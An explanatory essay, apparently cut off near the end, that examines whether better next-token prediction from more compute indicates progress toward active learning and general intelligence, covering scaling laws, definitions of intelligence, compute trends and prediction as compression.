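# Does better prediction from more computing power show that computers are nearing active learning and general intelligence?

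## The claim and the terms it depends on

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Since the late 2010s, developers have trained such models with more and more computing power, and the predictions have improved. The same models can also answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, although nobody built them separately for each job. Some researchers and companies take this as a sign that machines are close to general intelligence. In September 2026, George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported OpenAI's claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may have arrived, or become imminent, with its new model Astra. Critics answer that a system can be very good at matching patterns in familiar data and still be unable to learn something new by itself or to act without direction.

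### Five links

The optimistic argument is a chain of inferences:

1. More computing power lowers a model's prediction error.
2. Lower prediction error brings success on many tasks.
3. Success on many tasks shows an ability to learn in general.
4. A general learner can become an active learner, which chooses what to find out.
5. An active learner can act autonomously.

Any of these links could hold while the next one fails. If each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of holding when the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have only about a 33 percent chance.

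The best argument for optimism is that the success came from improving a general method of learning from data, which is evidence of progress in machine learning itself. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, played only chess, and improving it did nothing for translation or medical diagnosis. A language model, by contrast, gets better at many tasks when its developers improve its prediction of text.

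The best case for doubt concerns what the tests measure. A model that has processed millions of examples similar to a test question can answer by relying on that similarity. Its score then reflects how thoroughly the examples covered the test, and is little evidence of how the model would do on problems unlike them. The model also didn't choose the text it learned from or carry out a plan while learning, so a prediction score doesn't measure active learning or autonomy. A person can accept that learning methods have improved greatly and still regard the later links in the argument as unproven.

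### Prediction and its score

A predictor is a model that has learned to give probabilities for data it has not yet seen. The word suggestions above a phone's keyboard come from one. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ...", where a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words much lower ones. In symbols, the model estimates

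$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t),$$

the probability of the next item given all the items so far. For a language model the items are tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Sun" may be a single token, while "sunbathing" may come apart into "sun", "bath" and "ing".

Prediction error, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, averaged over the data. Lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of $p$ gives a loss of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so every halving of the probability adds one bit. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three symbols that come next, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2 bits per symbol. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives the example of a model that has only three tokens to choose from and assigns them probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89. The loss is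 about 0.17 bits if the third token follows and about 6.6 bits if the first one does.

Confident mistakes therefore bring large penalties, and a model does best in the long run by giving accurate probabilities. On a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of about 1.7 bits per toss, while a model that gives heads 0.5 has an average penalty of exactly 1 bit. No predictor can average less than 1 bit on that coin, because earlier tosses carry no information about the next. Text also has a minimum average penalty. For example, *AI and humanity's long conversation* includes a geometry passage in which even an attentive reader cannot be certain which point the missing word names.

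Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict a large fixed body of data. This is similar to reading every cookbook in a library and guessing each word before uncovering it, without ever entering a kitchen. Scaling laws describe the regular way in which the loss, a measure of prediction error, falls as compute grows.

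### Learning, choosing and acting

A low loss does not show how the model makes its predictions. The model may have formed a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that produce the data, which it can use for tasks beyond the one it was trained on. It may also rely on a shortcut, a regularity that predicts well on familiar data but fails when conditions change. For example, a commuter who has only memorised "left at the bakery" gets lost when the bakery closes, while one who knows the street plan can still find the way.

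Models can also learn after pretraining. In-context learning means getting better at a task by using information in the current input, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A reader does something similar when they come across an invented word in a novel and understand it by the end of the page. Continual learning means learning after deployment and retaining what was learned without losing earlier skills, as when an employee remembers in June what a client explained in March.

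In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score and changes so that it scores higher. A common example is a dog that learns tricks for treats. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that the dog's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, since it only wants more treats, but the trainer can reward almost any behaviour. So reinforcement learning can serve many goals through one simple signal.

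In active learning, the learner chooses what to observe, ask or try next so as to learn more. A player of twenty questions does this by asking "Is it alive?" early on, because either answer rules out many possibilities. Pretraining is closer to reading transcripts of other people's games. Reinforcement learning need not be active either, because a system can settle on the first action that brings a reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 per round. The explorer is behind after 100 rounds, with 36 points to about 90, but ahead after 1,000, with 936 to about 900.

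Autonomy is the pursuit of a goal over many steps without human direction. If a family asks one member to arrange a move to another city, that person acts autonomously by finding a flat, booking a van and making a new plan when the van breaks down. A stronger form of autonomy is setting one's own goals, such as deciding that the family should move. A language model on its own only produces output, so an autonomous system built on one also needs a harness, which is software that passes inputs to the model, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions.

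### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter show where definitions of intelligence differ by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns new things quickly, but the adult can do far more. "General intelligence" can likewise mean either the ability to learn quickly or the ability to do many things, and the inference from success on many tasks to general learning depends on which is meant.

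Legg and Hutter's own definition concerns success. From a survey of some 70 earlier definitions they distilled the formula that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version has an agent $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is

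$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which never exceeds 1. The set $E$ contains every environment of this sort whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The result is in effect an average of the agent's success, with simple environments counting most.

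One of their simple environments is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent notices and switches, and the sooner it switches, the more it collects. The measure therefore rewards fast learning, although it ignores how much computation the agent uses. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine fails in all the others. Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, since no program can compute $K$ for every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

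Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with more training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and for each task his formula comes down to

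$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} .$$

Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalization is the share of the solution that the system has to produce itself, because neither the initial system nor the best answer to the training examples supplies it. Chollet averages the result over a stated scope of tasks, preferably ones that matter to humans, and rejects Legg and Hutter's search for one absolute scale.

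A thought experiment separates the two definitions. Imagine engineers who work out in advance how best to act in the million simplest environments, and who store the answers in an enormous table. The machine looks up everything that has happened so far and makes the stored move. Its table even covers the biased coins, since after a long run of double heads the stored guess is two. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how an agent works inside, and these environments carry the largest weights, so the machine ranks high. On Chollet's formula it ranks at the bottom. Its priors are close to 1, its experience and generalization close to 0, and the fraction comes to about 0. Compare a learner that starts with a tenth of the solution, receives four tenths in training and works out the remaining half. For the same skill its fraction is 0.5 divided by 0.5, which is 1. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

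No such table exists, but part of the argument over language models is similar. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived when machines began to have language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended set of things. He treats the level of ability as a separate matter. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth of success and Bach about efficiency, so both could be right about the same model. Chollet concedes that it is generally impractical to quantify everything a system already knows, so measurement will not easily settle Bach's point.

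Neither definition is generally accepted. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient skill acquisition as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the idea of an underlying intelligence and measure how broadly and reliably a model performs. They found that people do not always prefer to use the models that do better on ARC, the family of puzzle tests that Chollet started, which now includes the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The choice of definition can therefore change which of two models looks more advanced.

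### Evidence, sufficiency and component

People who connect prediction with general intelligence may mean that prediction is evidence of it, sufficient for it, or part of it, and each claim needs a different argument.

Success at prediction should raise confidence that a system is generally intelligent, but how much depends on how often systems without general intelligence would succeed equally well. If success were ten times as likely with general intelligence as without it, odds of 1 to 10 would become even odds. Chollet's remarks on chess explain why this ratio can differ between people and machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine may have reached the same strength by another route. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does AI already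 have human-level intelligence?* that generally intelligent systems already exist "by reasonable standards" once the comparisons with humans are fair. Critics can accept every test result the paper cites and still dispute how likely those results were without general intelligence.

The claim that excellent prediction is sufficient for general intelligence is much stronger, and a single excellent predictor without general intelligence would refute it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, came close to making this claim in a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis article *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. Whether that is true depends on what counts as predicting well, and on which data. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that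 a certain type of neural network, if training minimises its next-token error, generates passages that no test of limited complexity can tell from real ones. This is a strong result about imitation, but it covers only documents from the same source as the training data and guarantees nothing about problems that the source never touches.

*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) argues that predicting the next token is not enough for general intelligence, because models that only do this lack persistent memory, an understanding of causes, and agency. Developers might add these through further training or a harness, and the resulting system might be generally intelligent in either sense, but prediction alone would still not have been enough.

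The component claim is the most modest. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls prediction "a core aspect of intelligence". *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that human brains also learn largely by predicting what their senses will report next. For example, a child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If so, "it only predicts the next token" describes how a model learned without specifying what it learned. This is a reason not to dismiss language models quickly, but it does not show that they have the other components of intelligence.

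Legg and Hutter's theory shows what one of those might be. AIXI, a mathematical ideal, is the agent with the highest possible score on their measure. It uses everything it has observed to estimate how likely each possible environment is, and from that it predicts what would follow each action. It then goes beyond prediction by comparing the possible courses of action and taking the one with the highest expected reward, which may mean giving up reward now to learn something useful for later.

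## How more computing power lowers prediction error

In the 1970s, many AI researchers tried to write human knowledge into programs by hand. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers asking doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turning the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked any expertise that the doctors could not put into words. Rich Sutton, who helped to develop reinforcement learning in the 1980s, later saw a pattern in the field's history that he called the "Bitter Lesson", in which general methods that use a great deal of computation usually beat attempts to copy human thinking.

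The Bitter Lesson is a rule of thumb and gives no figure for how much a model will improve, but researchers have measured the improvement for prediction.

### What the extra computation does

In pretraining, a language model processes a batch of text and gives probabilities for each next token. The training program compares these with the actual text and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each of the model's parameters, also called weights, would have reduced the error. It then moves all the parameters a little in the better direction and repeats this with the next batch.

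Developers can use more compute in training by adding parameters, which lets the model store finer patterns, or by adding text. More text contains more rare facts and phrases, and it also means more updates, because the model is updated after every batch. A small model trained briefly may learn that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is". The capital of Burkina Faso comes up less often, so learning it takes more text and more parameters.

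The cost follows a simple rule. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made a more detailed count for six models and came within about 10 percent of this rule.

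### The fitted law

Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final prediction errors:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

$L$ is the average loss per token. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra error from having a limited amount of text. The constants $A$ and $B$ scale these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, so no amount of compute removes it. It comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, like the 1 bit per toss that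 no predictor of a fair coin can avoid.

The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. They give the loss in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the parameter term comes to about 0.08 and the text term to about 0.16, so the loss is

$$1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 \approx 1.94 \text{ nats}$$

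before rounding of the separate terms. The training compute is about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes a hundred times the compute, the loss falls to about 1.81 nats. The reducible part, meaning everything above $E$, has gone from about 0.25 to 0.12. A hundredfold increase in compute has halved it.

When the loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81, the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 14 percent to 16 percent. These small gains multiply over a longer text. For a 100-token passage with average losses, the larger model gives the actual wording a probability about 200,000 times higher than the smaller one does.

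Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla predicted better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts.

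Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. A company with millions of users may therefore accept a slightly higher prediction error than it could have reached with the same training compute.

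### A correction to the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the formula's published constants fitted them badly. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused part of the poor fit. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The published constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla.

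The new fit has $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. Its optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter. The table applies both sets of constants to the same example.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss in nats, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss in nats, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
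| 700 billion | 14 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{27}$ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The Chinchilla paper's advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the paper was ambiguous about how many parameters its models had, by as much as 15.2 percent. They repeated the analysis with three different counts and got about the same ratio each time.

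The minimum error, $E$, is much less certain. Its two values differ by about 0.13 nats, which is as much as the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the error in the example. The fits are therefore good evidence that more compute lowers the error, but they don't reliably show how much further it can fall.

### Where the curve can break

The formula implies diminishing returns. With the original constants, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.12 nats and the second by about 0.06. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. Progress looks steady on such a graph, even though each further step takes many times more compute than the one before.

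A shortage of text would be more serious. If text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula gives a loss of at least 1.85 nats, even for a model of unlimited size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model on less than one full pass through the data, so their fit doesn't show what happens when developers have to repeat text. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would need about 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times what Chinchilla used. Even so, Epoch AI expected electric power to become the limit first, followed by the capacity to manufacture chips.

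Extrapolation is also risky, because a formula that fits small models well can be wrong for large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable training runs at large scale, and they saw signs of a bend in the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which extrapolated with smaller errors than the Hoffmann formula in most of the paper's tests. On one large collection of training runs, the new formula's error for larger models was about a third of the older one's, but their errors were nearly equal on the most distant extrapolations.

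The constants also depend on the kind of data. On the Pile, Chinchilla's loss was about half as high for computer code (0.34 bits per byte) as for web pages (0.67). Jurassic-1, an older and larger model, predicted most of the Pile worse than Chinchilla did, but it was clearly better on chat logs from a computer support channel. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a set of web pages and a set of code, the best balance between parameters and tokens hardly changed. The general shape of the law therefore seems to carry over from one kind of text to another, but the level of error does not, so a curve fitted to one kind cannot be used to forecast the error on another.

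### Compute and prediction since 2024

Until 2024, a model's training compute was a fair guide to how well it predicted, because pretraining used nearly all of it. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, the training that follows. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more post-training effectively, mainly reinforcement learning. This produced "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

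Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let developers use roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. Epoch considers this estimate rough because the data are limited and the effect varies between benchmarks.

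The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted as well as the final run.

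Reinforcement learning rewards successful answers, so it can raise a model's success on tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Having a model reason for longer when it is used does not change its weights. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations for each token it writes, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning require 200 times as many operations as a 50-token answer. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, but the model's prediction error on a fixed test text stays the same.

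Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. About half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he was repeating what people had written on social media.

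OpenAI has since published direct measurements of its models' prediction error in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The measure is log loss, which Pachocki calls "log-perplexity", on computer code kept out of training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. If the figures are in nats, the typical probability of the correct token has risen from about 37 percent to 40 percent and then to more than 45 percent. These losses are not comparable with the 1.94 nats in the worked example, because they were measured on code.

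*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on these figures, points out that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The error began to fall again with GPT-5.3. This history is uncertain because the set of test data is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may have affected the comparison. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape comes from how the error was measured.

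If the flat stretch is real, a good part of the gains in those years came from something other than better prediction. Epoch AI's overall index of model capabilities fits this reading. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

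Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020 (90 percent confidence interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute grows a hundredfold in a little under three years. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or some 850 times the compute of Chinchilla.

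Estimates of the computing power used to train individual models are much less reliable, because companies seldom publish the figures. Epoch AI estimates from comments about training cost that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with a range of $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{26}$, a factor of nine. The forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about $10^{27}$ FLOP for the more recent Claude Mythos, based on guesses about how many chips ran and for how many months.

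The fivefold trend describes the largest runs, which do not always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, so the largest runs can keep growing fivefold only by taking an ever larger share of the supply.

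Developers also get more out of each operation. Researchers measure this efficiency by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one, and their estimates vary widely:

- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an improvement of about 2 to 6 times a year, based on a study from 2024.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3 times a year from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
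- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given benchmark level, and gets about 60 times a year. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers a severalfold improvement each year most likely and does not rule out tenfold or more. It cautions that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. The improvement also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a gain of about 7.9-fold for very small models but estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold for models at the scale of 2023. Most of that larger gain came from replacing an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.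 Most of the rest came from the better balance of parameters and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models that combined designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. Over the period, improvements in the data reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12.0-fold, and improvements in the models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two savings multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. Their largest runs used only $10^{19}$ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4, so the proportions could differ substantially at the frontier. They also had to compare the models on simple benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on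 similar text.

If compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times, the combined effect is equivalent to about 15 times more compute each year. If compute grows 4 to 6 times and efficiency 2 to 6 times, the combined figure is between 8 and 36 times. This is only a rough measure, because efficiency gains at one scale may not carry over to another.

### Is the age of scaling ending?

In 2023, Sutskever linked good next-token prediction to an understanding of reality. Two years later, he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that an "age of research" was returning. His main reason was the finite supply of pretraining data. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, though he agreed it would make a difference. The disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 had already led to headlines that scaling was dead. Josh You of Epoch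 AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

The evidence on prediction itself supports the view that scaling still works. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend implied. It was expensive, though, and developers could get similar improvements from post-training for far less money. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites OpenAI's figures to support the claim in his title. The figures do show that prediction has improved again, but OpenAI's graph arranges the models by date, so it cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better data or methods.

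Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast. Patel said in the interview that he knew of no relationship for it as clean as the power law for pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that the rapid growth of post-training compute could not last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up a large part of the compute budget. It expected developers to then return to larger training runs overall.

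Sutskever narrowed his claim a few days after the interview was published. He wrote that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). He had told Patel that models generalise far worse than people do. A steadily falling loss on text like the training data does not refute this.

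## Why accurate prediction might require general ability

Several researchers argue that a model cannot keep improving its predictions just by collecting statistics about which words go together. Text contains sums, chess games, court judgments and laboratory results, and they argue that at some point a model can only predict these better by working out what produced them. If word statistics were enough, a fall in prediction error would be weak evidence of intelligence. The mathematical version of their argument comes from the theory of data compression.

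### Prediction as compression

Anyone with a good predictor can use it to compress files. The usual method, arithmetic coding, starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1. The sender's program divides this range into one piece for each possible first symbol, each as wide as the model's probability for that symbol. It keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides that piece in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. If the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three symbols in a message, the last piece is 1/64 wide. Each binary digit halves the range in which a number can lie, so the sender needs about six digits to identify that piece. The receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the symbols.

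Six bits is also the sum of the three log losses. A symbol with probability $p$ adds about $-\log_2 p$ bits to the code, so a text of $n$ tokens takes about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

bits. The method adds at most 2 bits to this sum, however long the text is. A language model that lowers its log loss is therefore also becoming a better compressor.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested how far this ability extends beyond text. They cut photographs and speech recordings into pieces of 2,048 bytes and had Chinchilla predict each piece. Chinchilla had learned mainly from text, and its weights stayed fixed during the test. Its predictions still compressed the images to 43.4 percent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 percent. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5 percent, and FLAC, designed for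 audio, reached 30.3 percent. Much smaller transformers that had learned only from Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the image files. Chinchilla had more parameters and more varied training data, so the comparison does not show which mattered. Its success probably came from in-context learning and did not necessarily require any knowledge of what the photographs show.

A compressor can also be used to predict text. If adding an "e" to a text lengthens the compressed file by 2 bits and adding a "q" lengthens it by 9, the compressor in effect gives "e" a probability of 1/4 and "q" a probability of 1/512. Predictors built this way have been much worse than language models. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) offers an explanation. It proves that an efficient compressor yields an equally good efficient predictor if it is monotone, meaning that the compressed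 texts keep the alphabetical order of the originals. Many compression methods lack this property, though arithmetic coding has it.

Without that property, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. A computer can easily calculate these functions but cannot feasibly reverse them. For example, a document might contain a long scrambled string followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor can read the whole document and store only the key, but a predictor reaches the string first and has to treat it as almost random. Some text therefore contains simple regularities that no practical next-token predictor can use.

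### Why a short code needs rules

A table of all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. At about 11 bits per answer, storing the answers takes about 11 million bits. A program that adds might take a few hundred bits, and it reproduces every entry. The digits of pi are a more extreme case. A program that only counts how often each digit follows another needs about 3.3 bits per digit, because every digit follows every other about equally often. A short program that calculates pi can produce any number of digits.

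Human writing contains many regularities of this kind, and a rule that applies in many places saves more bits than a rule that applies in only one. Counting, for instance, helps predict recipes, football reports and mathematical proofs. The shortest code for a large and varied library would therefore include many general rules, and a predictor that used them would succeed at a wide range of tasks.

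This reasoning depends on counting the size of the predictor as part of the code. Otherwise an enormous table that stored the whole library would appear to compress it perfectly. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its size, but the total came to 1,409 percent once they added the 14 gigabytes that the model takes up.

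The model's size matters less when compressing the text it learned from, because there is much more of that text. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens would fill about 5,600 gigabytes if a token covers four characters on average. At the worked example's loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token, the compressed text would take about 490 gigabytes, so the model and text together would take up about a ninth of the original space. Because the model is too small to store its training text word for word, most of the saving has to come from regularities in the text, although these can be as shallow as spelling and common phrases.

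The sender can also avoid sending the model if both sides start with the same untrained model and train it in step as the text is sent. The length of the code is then the length of the training program plus the sum of the losses during training. A learner that needs ten examples of a new pattern uses fewer bits than one that needs a thousand, so a short code requires fast learning as well as accurate predictions at the end. This brings compression closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Developers usually report only the loss at the end of training, which doesn't show how quickly the model learned.

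### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of prediction, described a predictor that takes this idea to its limit. It considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For a sequence $x$ of binary digits, the total weight is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x\ldots} 2^{-|p|} .$$

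$U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum covers every program $p$ that makes $U$ produce an output beginning with $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits, without surplus bits at the end. $M(x)$ is also the probability that $U$ would produce an output beginning with $x$ if someone chose each bit of its program by tossing a fair coin. Legg and Hutter later weighted their environments in a similar way.

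To predict the next digit $b$, the method compares the weight of the programs that continue with $b$ to the total weight so far:

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)} .$$

Suppose the data so far consist of 01 repeated 20 times. A program that repeats 01 forever might take 15 bits, while a program that prints these 40 digits and then switches to ones might take 45. The repeating program then has about a billion times as much weight, so the predictor confidently expects a 0. (The lengths are invented.)

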